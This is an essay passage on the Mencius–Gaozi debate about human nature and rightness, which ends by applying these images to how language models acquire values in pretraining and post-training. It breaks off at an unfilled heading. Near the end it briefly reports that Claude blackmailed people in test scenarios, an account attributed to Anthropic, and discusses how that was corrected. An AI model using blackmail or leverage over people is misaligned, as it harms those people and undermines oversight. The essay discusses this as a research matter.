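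The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the Mohist lesson to be that there is no such thing as human nature, because the environment produces nearly all of our motives. The story of King Ling's officers can't support a conclusion that strong. Hunger is clearly a natural tendency, and the officers still had it when they acted against it, and their bodies suffered. So people can go a long way against a natural tendency without losing it. Mencius could have used the story as an example of water held on a hill.

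The case also shows that "effort" is ambiguous. Jones counts the work that the teacher or corrupter has to do, and by that count starving the court of Chu was easy, since the king only had to make his taste known. His officers did the harder work of going hungry. A better comparison would keep the same king and rewards but reverse the taste. If he had liked stout officers, he would have had them within months, and none would have become too weak to stand without a wall's support. The difference shows that appetite leans toward eating.

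The matching comparison for morality is between a ruler who rewards kindness and one who rewards cruelty just as generously. One of the rival theories in 6A6 comes close, since it holds that the people loved goodness under good kings and violence under tyrants. But we don't learn from it which change came faster or was harder on the people.

Mozi's use of falling water raises a further problem for Mencius. Mozi applies the image to a tendency that rulers would produce with praise, rewards and punishments, while Mencius applies it to one that exists before any ruler acts. An observer who saw only the result couldn't tell which it was, since people who are readily kind may be so by nature or because their governments have long rewarded kindness. But Mozi also needs one fixed tendency. He explains all three cases by people's wish to go along with their superiors, and he never suggests that a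 ruler had to create that wish.

### Does everyone lean the same way?

Wang Chong, a sceptical writer of the first century CE, thought Gaozi and Mencius were both wrong to talk as if people were as uniform as water. In his essay *Inherent Nature* (the Chinese Text Project's title), he allows that Gaozi's image fits average people, who become good or bad according to what they practise. He compares them to white silk, which indigo dyes blue and cinnabar dyes red. But he thinks the very good and the very bad don't change. Danzhu and Shangjun, the sons of the sage kings Yao and Shun, grew up in excellent company, yet one turned out arrogant and the other cruel.

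Wang Chong argues against Mencius by citing people who were supposedly bad from the start. One was a baby whose first cry sounded like a wolf's to a relative, who predicted that he would ruin his clan. Wang Chong concludes that Mencius was right about people above the average and that Xunzi, who called human nature bad, was right about those below it.

The stories are weak evidence. Someone may well have thought of the wolf only after the clan had fallen, and a king's palace may be a worse place to bring up a boy than Wang Chong assumed. Still, if people lean in different directions, even a perfect comparison of effort across a whole country would reveal only the average leaning. Mencius makes a stronger claim, that nobody lacks the tendency to good. One genuine exception would refute it, but not the weaker claim that most people lean that way.

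## Does rightness come from inside a person?

In 6A3, after the willow and water analogies, Gaozi defines nature as *sheng*, life or what is inborn. Mencius asks whether this is like calling white "white", and Gaozi says it is. Mencius then asks whether the whiteness of a white feather is like that of white snow, and the whiteness of snow like that of white jade. Gaozi again says yes. The chapter ends with Mencius asking whether, in that case, a dog's nature is like an ox's, and an ox's like a human being's.

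The commentary that accompanies Stanford University's word list explains why Mencius brings up feathers and jade. Many words change meaning with the thing they describe, as "love" does when it moves from a sister and her brother to a young woman and her suitor. "White" keeps the same meaning, and Mencius gets Gaozi to agree that "nature" does too. Everything that lives is alive in the same sense, so if nature is life, all living things should have the same nature. Most people of the period would have found that conclusion wildly implausible, but according to the commentary it isn't a contradiction, and many thinkers have defended it.

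Mencius's argument also works only if Gaozi uses "nature" to mean the bare fact of being alive. If he means whatever a creature has at birth, the word can keep one meaning while creatures' natures differ, just as "weight" means the same thing for a dog and an ox although the ox is heavier. Gaozi's mistake, if he made one, was to agree that "nature" works like "white".

Lau and Graham both treat Mencius's question about the dog and the ox as decisive, and Lau thinks not even Gaozi was prepared to say that a man's nature is no different from a dog's. Chong sees no sign in the chapter that Gaozi is at a loss. On his reading, Gaozi thinks that "good" and "not good" don't apply to nature, which consists of the biological drives that people share with animals. People still differ from animals, in his view, because they can be shaped to be benevolent and righteous. Chong borrows an earlier scholar's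 comparison with Socrates, who is mortal, as all men are, but whose mortality isn't all there is to him.

This defence requires Gaozi to concede that people are born with something oxen lack, even if it is only a greater capacity to be taught. If oxen and people began with exactly the same nature, the same upbringing should make both righteous, but it doesn't work on oxen. The concession is small, and Gaozi can still call human nature neutral, since a creature that can learn good manners can also learn to steal.

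### The old man, the horse and the roast

In 6A4 Gaozi says that the appetites for food and sex are nature, and that benevolence is internal while rightness is external. This contrast is surprising because in 6A1 he treated the two virtues alike, as cups made from the same willow. The philosopher Franklin Perkins favours the explanation that the argument in 6A3 has made Gaozi concede that benevolence has a beginning in human nature. Law finds this an odd response, because many animals care for their own kind, so conceding benevolence would do little to distinguish people from dogs and oxen.

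Mencius asks Gaozi why he draws the contrast. Gaozi answers that he treats an older man as older because of the man's age, which doesn't come from Gaozi. In the same way, he treats a white thing as white because of its whiteness, which is outside him. Honouring the old stands for rightness in the rest of the conversation, though neither man says whether it is the main case or one of many.

Mencius replies that age is unlike whiteness. There may be no difference between taking a white horse to be white and taking a white man to be white, but surely we don't regard the age of an old horse as we regard the age of an old man. We notice both ages but honour only the man's, so age alone can't explain the honour. The rest of the explanation may lie in the person who does the honouring. It may also lie in the old man, who, unlike the horse, has probably raised children and supported his community.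 Mencius's reply therefore shows a gap in Gaozi's account without showing what fills it.

Mencius also asks who is righteous, the old man or the man who treats him as old. It can only be the second. Chong takes the point to be that rightness comes from the person who shows respect. The act does come from that person, but this leaves open what makes it right. Similarly, a surveyor does the measuring himself, but whether his measurement is correct depends on the field.

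Gaozi next in effect proposes a test of whether our response to someone changes when only whose relative they are changes. He loves his own younger brother but not the younger brother of a man from Qin, a state far to the west, so he says the explanation lies in himself and calls benevolence internal. He honours an old man from Chu just as he honours the old men of his own family, so he says the explanation lies in their age and calls rightness external. The verb behind "explanation" means "to please" in the received text, but it may stand for another that means "to explain". Chong prefers "please", which brings Gaozi's benevolence close to an appetite.

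Mencius replies that we enjoy a roast cooked by a man from Qin as much as we enjoy our own, and asks whether the enjoyment of roast is therefore external too. By Gaozi's test it should be, but Gaozi began by counting the appetite for food as part of our nature. Chong writes out the two arguments line by line and shows that they have the same form, so the absurd result for roast discredits the reasoning about respect.

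This is Mencius's best argument in the debate so far. If a person responds in the same way to two different things, the response must follow some feature that the two share, but that doesn't show why the feature matters to the person. Roast from anywhere will please a man who likes roast but not a man with a fever, and the same may be true of old age and respect. The example removes Gaozi's reason for denying that respect works like appetite, but it doesn't prove that it does.

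### Six things "external" could mean

Mencius and Gaozi never define "internal" and "external", and modern interpreters disagree about what the two are debating. Law sorts the interpreters' proposals into six types, grouped under four questions. "Heart" in the table translates *xin*, which in classical Chinese refers to the organ of both thought and feeling.

| Law's question | What "rightness is external" would mean |
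|---|---|
| Does human nature include a disposition toward rightness? | It includes none. |
| What makes a right act obligatory? | (a) Never its fit with a natural human disposition. (b) Never its fit with anything in human nature. (c) Never its fit with anything in the person. |
| How does a person recognise what is right? | Not from anything in the heart. |
| Must a person feel a certain way to do right? | No. Feelings are irrelevant. |

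All six can be true together, though Mencius would have disliked the first, since he thought that rightness grows from an inborn sense of shame. Law finds that all six make about equally good sense of 6A4 and of 2A2, where Mencius complains that Gaozi never understood rightness because he treated it as external.

Law reads the willow analogy to mean that neither virtue fits anything in human nature. If "external" meant "foreign to human nature", Gaozi would then have to call benevolence external too, but he calls it internal. That rules out the first reading, along with (a) and (b), as the sense of the word, even though Mencius probably believed that Gaozi held all three views. Law leaves the other three open for Gaozi's own statement, with a slight preference for the one about feelings. Mencius makes a similar contrast himself in 6A11, where he calls benevolence the human heart and rightness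 the human road, as if benevolence were more about how to be and rightness more about how to act.

### The villager and the ancestor

In 6A5, Meng Jizi argues that rightness is external. Chong presumes he was a follower of Gaozi, though the chapter never mentions Gaozi. Meng Jizi asks Mencius's disciple Gongduzi why he calls rightness internal, and Gongduzi answers that in doing right we act out our respect.

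Meng Jizi then describes a village feast attended by Gongduzi's eldest brother and a neighbour one year older than the brother. Gongduzi says he respects his brother more but would pour wine for the neighbour first. Meng Jizi concludes that rightness must come from outside a person, since the man Gongduzi honours is not the one he respects more.

Gongduzi has no answer and goes to Mencius, who tells him how to reply. Gongduzi should ask his questioner whether he respects his uncle or his younger brother more, and the man will say his uncle. Gongduzi should then ask whom he respects more at a sacrifice where the younger brother plays the part of a dead ancestor, as the ritual required of some member of the family. The man will say his brother, because of the position the brother occupies that day. Gongduzi can then reply that the villager is also respected because of his position. Ordinary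 respect belongs to the elder brother, and temporary respect belongs to the villager.

Meng Jizi is unmoved. He says he respects his uncle or his brother as the situation calls for, so respect still depends on what is outside. Gongduzi replies that people drink hot things in winter and cold things in summer, and asks whether eating and drinking are external too.

Gongduzi's example of drinks completes the argument that began with the roast. Gaozi argued that rightness is external because a response stays the same in different cases, and Meng Jizi argued that it is external because a response varies with the circumstances. Thirst and appetite show both patterns, yet they are still our own. Chong concludes that neither sameness nor variation shows whether a response is internal.

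Mencius's script is harder to understand. Many interpreters have read it as a psychological claim that people really do come to feel greater respect for the villager while the wine goes round, and for the younger brother during the sacrifice. Law thinks this can't be right, because it's hard to believe that anyone reveres a little brother more than an uncle for the part he is playing. One early ritual text suggests that the performer might be small enough to need holding. Law imagines a retiring professor who is too ill to collect an honour and sends a grandchild. A younger colleague hands over the souvenir with great care, out of regard for the professor, and nobody expects the colleague to revere the grandchild. Also, if people's feelings obviously shifted this way, Gongduzi would not have been stumped, and Mencius would not have answered a hard case with a harder one.

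On Law's own reading, Mencius grants that act and feeling do not match at the feast, but denies that this shows anything about rightness in general. Serving someone first, with ceremony, can show regard only because people usually feel the regard they show. The example of the younger brother in his ancestor's role makes this clear, since serving him looks so strange by ordinary standards. Law concludes that in 6A5 Mencius is resisting the view that a person's feelings are irrelevant to whether he does right. To do so, Mencius needs to show only that feeling is essential to the central cases, which would explain why the book never has him say explicitly that rightness is internal.

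Law's argument has some force, since enemies can shake hands politely only because friends shake hands too. But it supports less than Mencius probably wanted. It shows that a custom of showing respect depends on somebody feeling it. A boy from a cold household could pour wine in the right order all his life without feeling respect, relying on other people's sincerity to give the gesture its meaning. And some right acts, such as repaying a loan on the agreed day, don't seem to express a feeling at all.

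Whoever pours for the villager should at least do it attentively and take him seriously, and Mencius might count that as the inner part of the act. Law replies on Meng Jizi's behalf that a person can decide to pay attention, much as he can decide to pour, so attentiveness may be a way of acting rather than a feeling.

### What Mencius proved

Lau concludes that in these two chapters Mencius and Gongduzi tried to show that their opponents had not established that rightness is external, but did not go on to establish that it is internal. This reading fits the examples of the roast and the drinks, which are both counterexamples to an inference.

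Chong takes Gaozi's "internal" to refer to motives that work like hunger or the pleasure of a taste. He argues that Mencius is questioning the terms themselves, because neither benevolence nor rightness is internal in the way that a taste for roast is. Most readers suppose instead that Mencius accepts Gaozi's sense, agrees that benevolence is internal and only wants to show that rightness is too. Chong illustrates the difference between a taste and a virtue with Dorothea in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who is disappointed to find the villagers too well off to need her charity. One could advise her to take her compassion elsewhere, as one might send a house-buyer to the next street, but one couldn't sensibly say that to someone worried about a particular child.

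That is a good account of compassion, but it's less certain that Mencius had it in mind in 6A4. His answer there compares respect with a liking for roast, and he never says the comparison is meant to show how unlike they are. Brys (2022), in *The Difference Between Ren and Yi*, makes a related objection to Chong, pointing out that 6A5 opens with Gongduzi defending the claim that rightness is internal, as though his side were content with the word "internal". Lau's verdict requires fewer assumptions.

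Brys suggests that Gaozi used "internal" and "external" to mean inside and outside the household, rather than inside and outside a person. The evidence is the *Liu De* ("Six Virtues"), one of the bamboo manuscripts that archaeologists recovered in 1993 from a tomb at Guodian, in Hubei, dating from around Mencius's time. Like Gaozi, it calls benevolence internal and rightness external, but it uses "internal" to mean inside the household. It lists father, son and husband as internal positions, and ruler, minister and wife as external ones. On Brys's reading, Gaozi holds that family ties affect what benevolence requires of a person but not what rightness requires, so an old man deserves honour for being old, whoever his relatives are. Mencius replies that we honour people for their relation to us, such as uncle or elder brother, so family ties matter to rightness too.

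The proposal explains why Gaozi talks about his own brother and a stranger's. It also avoids a fault that Brys finds in the reading about feelings, which requires Gaozi to have an example of someone doing right without respect, though he never gives one. But Brys's proposal fits poorly with Gaozi's first explanation of "external", where he says that he goes by a whiteness outside himself, which has nothing to do with the household. Brys's complaint about the missing example is also unconvincing for 6A5, where Meng Jizi's feast is at least an attempt to give one.

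Whatever Gaozi meant, the Guodian manuscripts show that he was less isolated than the *Mencius* makes him look. Lai (2019), in *Emotional Attachment and Its Limits*, finds several passages that support his view and at least one that supports Mencius's, which says the cultivated person should look for moral resources within himself. She also finds a practical reason for the external view, which is that affection is limited. A man who honoured only the old people he was fond of would not honour the old man from Chu, and some of these writers seem to have turned to rightness to cover people for whom one feels no affection.

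Another Guodian text takes a position between Mencius and Gaozi. In Lai's translation, those who know rightness "have the ability to bring it within". The version in Ivanhoe (2023), *Nature Comes from the Mandate*, says that the right "hones" our nature, circumstances draw it out, and practice nurtures it. Rightness could start outside a person and still need something inside to work on, as a whetstone needs a blade.

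### Conforming and being disposed

The word "internal" has been used for two different questions, where a person's rightness came from and what makes him act rightly now.

The second question calls for a distinction that Mencius draws in 4B19, where he says that the legendary sage king Shun acted *from* benevolence and rightness and did not merely put them into practice. Lai connects this with Mencius's question about the old man and the person who honours him, which can be read as asking whether rightness belongs to acts or to the people who do them. A person conforms to rightness when he does what the situation calls for, whether from habit, fear of gossip, or any other reason, such as a rule he has learned. He is disposed to rightness when something settled in him makes him see what is called for and care about doing it. The disposed person also responds to the situation, so Gaozi can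 be correct that the old man's age calls for honour, and Mencius can still ask why the person honouring him responds to it.

Someone who acts from inner respect and someone who only follows custom would pour the wine in the same order at Meng Jizi's feast. To tell them apart, someone would have to watch them at a table where nobody minded the order, or in a village where everyone served the richest man first.

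Knowing that a person is disposed to act rightly would not settle where the rightness came from. A pupil might learn from a strict teacher to honour the old and come to care about it himself. Gaozi would then be right about the source, even though the pupil was disposed to honour the old. According to Kwong-loi Shun, whom Chong cites, this was close to Gaozi's own method: he adopted a doctrine first and then shaped his motives to match. In 2A2 Mencius predicts that the method will fail. He says that rightness does not come to a person from outside for him to take, and that a man whose actions leave his heart unsatisfied will lose the energy to keep them up. Gaozi could answer that a heart can learn to be satisfied by what it has been taught, and nothing in 6A3, 6A4 or 6A5 shows that it can't.

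## How virtue grows and how it is lost, according to Mencius

In his exchanges with Gaozi, Mencius mostly attacks Gaozi's comparisons. He gives his own account of where morality comes from in the neighbouring chapters and in books two and three. Its best-known example is a child at the edge of a well.

In 2A6 Mencius asks his hearers to imagine suddenly seeing a small child about to fall into a well. Anyone, he says, would feel alarm and pity, and not because they wanted the parents' favour or the neighbours' praise, or disliked the child's screams. Eno points out that Mencius's claim is about how everyone would feel, not what they would do, so a coward might feel the same alarm as a hero but not try to help.

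People feel pity so suddenly on seeing a child about to fall into a well that they have no time for calculation, but the pity could still come from upbringing. An adult winces just as fast at a grammatical mistake in his own language, and he had to learn the grammar. Gaozi could say that people feel pity at the well because their parents taught them pity long ago. Mencius offers some evidence from earlier in life when he says in 7A15 that even infants in arms know to love their parents. Gaozi might well accept this, since he counted love for his own younger brother as internal. But a baby's love for its mother is very different from pity for a stranger's child.

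Mencius thinks people have four such feelings, as surely as they have four limbs. Compassion is the beginning of benevolence, and shame is the beginning of righteousness. Deference is the beginning of ritual propriety, which covers ceremony and good manners, and the sense of right and wrong is the beginning of wisdom. In 2A6 he argues only for compassion, but in 6A10 he gives a thought experiment for shame. He says a traveller who would die without a bowl of rice would still refuse it if it were offered with a curse, and a beggar would refuse it if the giver had trampled on it.

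Mencius adds that anyone without these feelings is not a person. This makes his claim impossible to refute, because no human being could be a counterexample, not even the vicious babies in Wang Chong's stories. Without this addition, his claim is that practically everyone feels some pity on seeing a child about to fall into a well, which can be tested and is very likely true.

### Beginnings and finished virtues

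Mencius's word for these beginnings is *duan*, usually translated as "sprouts", though Eno prefers "seeds". A person can have the sprout of a virtue and still behave very badly. In 1A7 King Xuan of Qi sees an ox being led to slaughter for the consecration of a bell. He can't bear its frightened look, so he has his men use a sheep instead. His subjects think he is being stingy. Mencius believes the pity was real, but he knows that the king taxes them heavily and sends them to die in his wars. The king had seen the ox but not the sheep, and he rarely sees the farmers. Shame can be just as inconsistent. In 6A10 Mencius complains that people who would refuse rice from someone who insulted them will accept an enormous salary without asking whether it is proper.

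Mencius therefore tells the king to "extend" his pity. In 7B31 he gives the general rule: everyone has some things they cannot bear, and benevolence comes from extending this reaction to the things they do bear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the king has to notice that his subjects resemble the ox in the way that matters, feel for them what he felt for the ox, and then change his policies. Noticing is the easy part, but a king could agree that his farmers suffer as much as the ox did and still feel nothing. Scholars disagree about how seeing the likeness could produce the feeling.

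The two main chapters on the sprouts don't quite match. In 2A6 compassion is the beginning of benevolence, but in the Chinese of 6A6 Mencius says that compassion *is* benevolence. Eno avoids the difficulty by writing "seed" in both places. *Relativnost pojma ren (človečnost)*, an essay on the two chapters, distinguishes two senses of "benevolence", the one a person starts with and the one that develops from it. This fits 6A19, where Mencius says that even the finest grain is worse than wild grasses if it doesn't ripen, and that benevolence also depends on ripening.

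*Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6*, a post on a blog about Chinese philosophy, argues that it is a mistake to read *duan* as "sprout". According to the post, the word doesn't mean that anywhere else, and nothing else in 2A6 concerns plants. Mencius compares the four feelings there to a fire beginning to catch and a spring beginning to flow, and fire and water spread without changing in kind. The post concludes that Mencius is telling people to use an ability they already have, not to cultivate one. This reading of 2A6 is plausible, because Mencius wants to stop rulers from making the excuse that they are unable to be good. But he compares moral development to growing plants in several other chapters, whatever *duan* means. In 2A2 he also says that the energy behind right action builds up through a long accumulation of right acts, so practice changes the person as well as giving existing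 feelings more chances to show.

### Healthy conditions

On Graham's reading of nature as healthy development, people can be good by nature even if, like most orange seeds, they never develop properly. It would count against Mencius if many people grew up under good conditions and turned out no better than the rest.

This test is empty if "good conditions" just means the conditions that make people good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mencius* reports that Graham himself considered this objection decisive.

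The best reply is to describe the conditions without mentioning goodness, and then look at how people turn out. Mencius does this in 6A7, where he says that most young men behave well in years of good harvest and badly when the harvest fails. We can tell whether a harvest was good without knowing how the young men behave. He then compares people to barley. Seeds sown at the same time in similar soil all ripen by the summer solstice, and any differences come from the soil, the rain or the farmer's work. Ramsey, in *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 2*, likens the soil to a person's family and culture, and the sun to a good role model.

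The reply still involves some value judgments. Schwitzgebel (2005), in *Human Nature and Moral Development in Mencius, Xunzi, Hobbes, and Rousseau*, calls a trait natural if it arises through normal development in a normal, nourishing environment, and not from injury, disease, malnutrition or outside imposition. A Doberman's cropped ears are common but not natural, because somebody cut them. Schwitzgebel admits that people may disagree about what is "normal" or "imposed", and suggests that anyone who finds this intolerable should stop using the word "natural". Mencius's judgments about what is normal are no more questionable than a doctor's judgment that a certain height is stunted.

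### Four views of human nature

In 6A6 Gongduzi contrasts Mencius's view with three others: that human nature is neither good nor bad, that it can become either, and that some people are good by nature and others bad. Mencius answers that human nature is good, meaning that people are inherently able to become good, and that if they become bad, the fault is not in what they were born with.

As Jones observes, this is weaker than the claim in 6A2 that people tend toward good. *The Religious Dimension of Mencius' Theory of the Goodness of Human Nature* (2024) tries to reconcile the two claims by denying that the sentence is a definition. It argues that Mencius is only describing ordinary experience, in which people do both good and bad things, and that his real view of nature comes later. But Mencius immediately adds that this is what he means by "good", so the sentence is hard to read as anything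 but his own position.

The rest of his answer separates him from the people who say that human nature can become good or bad. He lists the four feelings again, says that everyone has them, and denies that they were welded onto us from outside. He lists no inborn feelings that incline people toward cruelty. If he is right, people start with something that favours goodness, and his argument doesn't depend only on the modest definition.

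But Mencius also thinks people are born with appetites, which often lead them astray. In 6A15 Gongduzi asks why some people become great and others petty, given that all are equally human. Mencius answers that great people follow the greater part of themselves, the heart, and petty people follow the lesser parts, such as the eyes and ears. Things attract the eyes and ears, but the heart can reflect. Eno comments that by "nature" Mencius means only part of what people are born with. Mencius and Gaozi therefore disagree partly about which inborn tendencies count as nature.

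The Daoist Zhuangzi, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reads him, complained that the sprouts of benevolence and righteousness were so hopelessly tangled that nobody could tell them from weeds. Mencius would answer with 6A14, where he says that only a worthless gardener neglects fine trees to tend thorn bushes, but this assumes that we already know which are the thorns. He offers some support for that assumption in 6A7, saying that all hearts take pleasure in what is right, just as all mouths enjoy the cooking of the chef Yi Ya. But people also agree in enjoying rich food that makes them ill, so a shared taste for something doesn't show that it is good for us.

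The view that people have different natures is harder to answer. The barley analogy can explain why one village behaves better than another, but not why the sage king Shun and his wicked brother Xiang turned out so differently. Mencius could appeal to effort. In 6A9 he describes two pupils of the country's best player of *yi*, a board game ancestral to go. One concentrates, while the other daydreams about shooting a passing goose and learns less, although he is no less intelligent. But this doesn't explain why only one of them concentrated. Gongduzi raises much the same question in 6A15, when he asks why some people follow the greater part of themselves. Mencius replies that the heart succeeds if it reflects and fails if it doesn't, but he doesn't explain why some people reflect and others don't. If some are born more inclined to reflect, the view that people have different natures is partly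 right.

### Ox Mountain

Mencius explains in 6A8 how people lose their original heart. Ox Mountain, outside the capital of Qi, once had beautiful woods, but people from the city cut them down. Rain and dew brought up new shoots, and then cattle and sheep ate those too. People who see the bare slope suppose that it never had trees. Mencius says the same happens to a man who has let go of his original heart. Each night's rest restores him a little, but his conduct during the day undoes it, until the rest is no longer enough. Others see him behaving like a beast and conclude that he never had any capacity for good.

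The Ox Mountain story is a warning against judging a thing's nature from its present state. It supports no stronger conclusion, because a bare mountain doesn't show that trees once grew there. To know that, we would need someone who remembers the woods or a few new shoots. Mencius suggests that people do have such shoots in the quiet of the early morning, when even a corrupt man's likes and dislikes come slightly closer to other people's. If a man had no such moments left, we couldn't tell from looking at him whether he had lost his goodness or never had any.

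Mencius isn't clear about whether virtue can be lost permanently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he thinks people can squander their innate goodness but never lose it altogether. This fits 6A11, where he says that learning is just the search for one's lost heart, and complains that people look for stray chickens and dogs but not for their hearts. 6A8 is less hopeful. Mencius says there that anything shrivels when it loses what nourished it, and sheep that graze a hill for long enough will kill the roots as well. He probably never settled the question, since he was trying to persuade people to start looking after themselves before the loss became permanent.

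In 6A2 circumstances force water uphill, and in 6A7 hunger ruins young men. In the Ox Mountain passage (6A8), however, a man does much of the damage himself, because his daily conduct destroys his goodness as axes destroy the mountain's trees. Mencius can therefore blame people for becoming bad while still denying that badness is in their nature.

### The man of Song

People can also ruin a plant by trying too hard to help it. In 2A2 Mencius tells of a farmer from Song who worried that his seedlings weren't growing, so he pulled each one up a little. He came home exhausted and told his family that he had been helping the plants to grow. His sons ran out and found the seedlings withered. Mencius says that people who give up on the task are like farmers who don't weed, but those who pull at the seedlings are worse because they do harm.

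Mencius tells the story while criticising Gaozi. A disciple has asked whether high office would disturb Mencius's heart, and Mencius replies that his heart has been steady since he was forty, though Gaozi's was steady earlier. Gaozi's rule was that if he couldn't find something in doctrine he should not look for it in his heart, and if he couldn't find it in his heart he should not look for it in his *qi*, the body's energy. Mencius accepts the part about *qi* but not the part about doctrine. He thinks the energy for right action fails when the heart is unsatisfied, so on his account someone who makes his conduct fit a doctrine without asking whether his heart agrees is pulling at the seedlings.

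Gaozi's method apparently worked, which is a problem for Mencius. Mencius himself says that Gaozi achieved a steady heart before he did, and he never reports that Gaozi lost it. The Mohists, who were also hostile to Gaozi, similarly suspected that he was straining. Mozi compared him to a man standing on tiptoe, but this too was a prediction, and the Mohists did not record a collapse either.

Mencius accepts some interference, since he wants the farmer to weed. The farmer of Song went wrong by trying to produce the growth himself. He could have tended the soil, weeded, and let the plants grow at their own speed.

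### What has to come from outside

Mencius describes what people need in practical detail. In 3A3 he tells Duke Wen, ruler of the small state of Teng, that common people without a steady livelihood lose their steadiness of heart, and that a ruler who lets this happen and then punishes them is trapping them. He objects to an old tax fixed at the average harvest, because it took the full amount even in bad years and drove families into debt and starvation. He proposes that eight families each farm their own plot and share the work on a ninth, whose crop would go to the state. He says the duke should then set up schools to teach people how to treat one another.

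Teaching is harder to accept as nourishment than food or safety, because a teacher can tell a child what to think. If healthy conditions include years of lessons on how sons should treat their fathers, Gaozi would also expect people who grow up under them to treat their fathers well. In 3A4 Mencius himself quotes the sage king Yao's instructions for teaching the people, which include "straighten them upright". Xunzi used a very similar image when he compared people to crooked wood that needs steaming and pressing.

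*Xunzi and Mencius Meld*, another post on the same blog, argues that if Mencius thought people needed moral training, he barely differs from Xunzi, who agreed that anyone in the street could become a sage. It proposes that Mencius thought people needed very little training and would become good under stable conditions if nobody spoiled them. The story of the farmer of Song fits this reading, but Mencius's support for schools doesn't, and neither does his remark in 3A4 that people with food and clothes but no instruction are not much better than animals.

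Schwitzgebel argues that even if virtue requires training, drawing it out differs from imposing it. A board gets its straightness from the frame, whereas an oak's shape is in some sense already in the sprout and doesn't have to come from the soil. On this view, a Mencian teacher gets pupils to reflect on reactions they already have, as Mencius does when he asks King Xuan why he spared the ox. Schwitzgebel warns against taking this too far, since Mencius also valued ritual and the classics and held people to strict rules. Wong (2015), in *Early Confucian Philosophy and the Development of Compassion*, argues that the images of craft, water and sprouts capture different aspects of human nature.

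Gaozi and Mencius both accept that people need shaping, so the open question is how much of the result was there beforehand. The answer may differ from virtue to virtue. A parent who wants a child to pity a beaten dog may only have to point at the dog. But no child can tell by looking at the guests that a villager should be served wine before an elder brother. Someone has to teach that rule, even if the child was born ready to respect both men.

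## What the images predict when applied to trained values

We can also ask how much of a language model's behavior was present before post-training. After post-training, an assistant consoles a grieving stranger and refuses to help a poisoner. Its base model may already have been strongly disposed to do both, or hardly at all. To apply the debate to AI, we can compare the base model's dispositions to human nature, post-training to the work of the carver, ditch-digger or farmer, and the assistant's values to the finished virtues. "Values" here means only settled patterns in how the assistant behaves and in the reasons it gives.

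Schwitzgebel argues that a theory of human nature is roughly a theory of how moral education should go, and that we can investigate which theory is nearest the truth. This is hard to do with people, because nobody can raise the same child twice. But developers can copy a base model exactly, train one copy to be kind and the other to be cruel, and compare how much effort each takes. Mozi's stories about kings and the rival theories in 6A6 don't offer such a controlled comparison.

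### Where the match is poor

Engineers shape a base model's nature by choosing the text it learns from, and some have chosen it with morals in mind. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes training models to imitate internet text while also using scores for how well the text fits human preferences. Introducing human feedback this early often worked better than waiting until fine-tuning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, changed a base model's expectations about AI by training it further on invented stories in which AIs behave well.

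*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) would go further, presenting the training text as first-person experience in a chosen order, much as parents bring up a child. The proposal is closer to Gaozi than to Mencius, despite the comparison with parenting. A Mencian parent relies on the child's already having some compassion, whereas these engineers would put the values in themselves, early enough that the model could not function without them. In terms of Gaozi's image, this is like breeding a willow that grows cups. Pretraining would have imposed the values, but they would already be natural to the model when post-training began, so we can call a model's values "drawn out" or "put in" only relative to a stage of training.

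Mencius's sprouts are feelings, which raises another difficulty. A base model can write a convincing description of alarm at a child's danger because it has learned from many human descriptions of fear and pity, but the description is no evidence that the model feels anything. The predictions below therefore concern only behaviour. This restriction leaves out more of Mencius's image than of Gaozi's, because Gaozi's comparison of human nature to a willow doesn't depend on feelings.

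Models also lack a clear counterpart to the pupil's own effort. Ramsey suggests that for Mencius each person is the farmer of his own sprouts, with ritual and social norms as tools. A model can't daydream through its training, as the student does in 6A9, because the algorithm adjusts it whether it "attends" or not. The nearest thing may be constitutional AI, in which, as Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Positive Alignment*, a model criticises its own answers against explicit principles to produce further training material. But the developers choose the principles and set the exercise.

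### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have applied Confucian ideas to AI, but nobody seems to have worked through the Mencius–Gaozi images one by one. In *Mencius and human nature*, an article for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, Yang (2025) asks whether we should trust in innate virtue, as Mencius did, now that machines learn from data full of human bias. The article doesn't describe how developers train a model, so it gives no way to choose between the images. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves to future research the question of how agents that learn from rewards could acquire obligations inspired by Confucian ren, with growth mattering more than the best possible outcome.

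Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, makes the much stronger claim that the philosopher Harvey Lederman worked Wang Yangming's notion of "genuine knowledge" into the training of Anthropic's Claude models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang was a Ming dynasty Confucian who drew heavily on Mencius, so this would be the nearest thing yet to a Mencian training method. But the work by Lederman that Xie cites dates from 2022, before that model existed, so it can't show what went into the model's training. Kutasov and colleagues, who work on that training, attribute the improvement to other changes, especially teaching the reasons behind good conduct.

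Anthropic consults religious, philosophical and cultural communities about what it calls the moral formation of AI, and the Cosmos Institute counts more than a dozen such meetings. Anthropic hopes these conversations will inform which values it trains Claude to have and which behaviours it tests. In Gaozi's image of carving cups from willow wood, this advice concerns which cup to make and leaves open what the wood is like, meaning what the model is like before it is trained on those values.

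The blog essay *Rousseau with GPUs* comes closer to the debate. It responds to Anthropic's explanation that Claude learned to blackmail people in test scenarios from stories about evil AIs, and that better stories and principles helped correct this. The essay compares Anthropic's account to Rousseau's *Emile*, in which society corrupts a naturally good child unless a tutor controls what the child meets. It then poses a dilemma. If the model merely absorbs what it reads, it absorbed the good material as blindly as the bad. If it has something like judgment, that judgment may have produced the blackmail, and Anthropic has to explain where the judgment came from.

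The dilemma leaves out a common case. Children absorb their first language without judging it and then use it to judge whether a sentence sounds right. Something similar could happen to a model, whose judgment would then come entirely from its training and still be its own. The comparison with Rousseau also has a weakness, which a Mencian reading would share. Rousseau's child exists before society influences him, but before pretraining Claude was only random numbers, not an innocent creature, and the text that supposedly corrupted it also made it able to write.

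At least one essayist has looked for Mencius's four feelings in language models and found none of them. The version posted as *Alignment is aiming at the wrong target* objects that every current method "pastes judgment on from the outside", and that nothing in the model innately knows or cares. Mencius denies something very similar about people in 6A6, where he says that the virtues were not welded onto us. The post may be right about where a model's judgment comes from, but that doesn't show that the model lacks judgment, just as a pupil of Gaozi's who learned to honour the old need not be pretending.

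### Five things to measure

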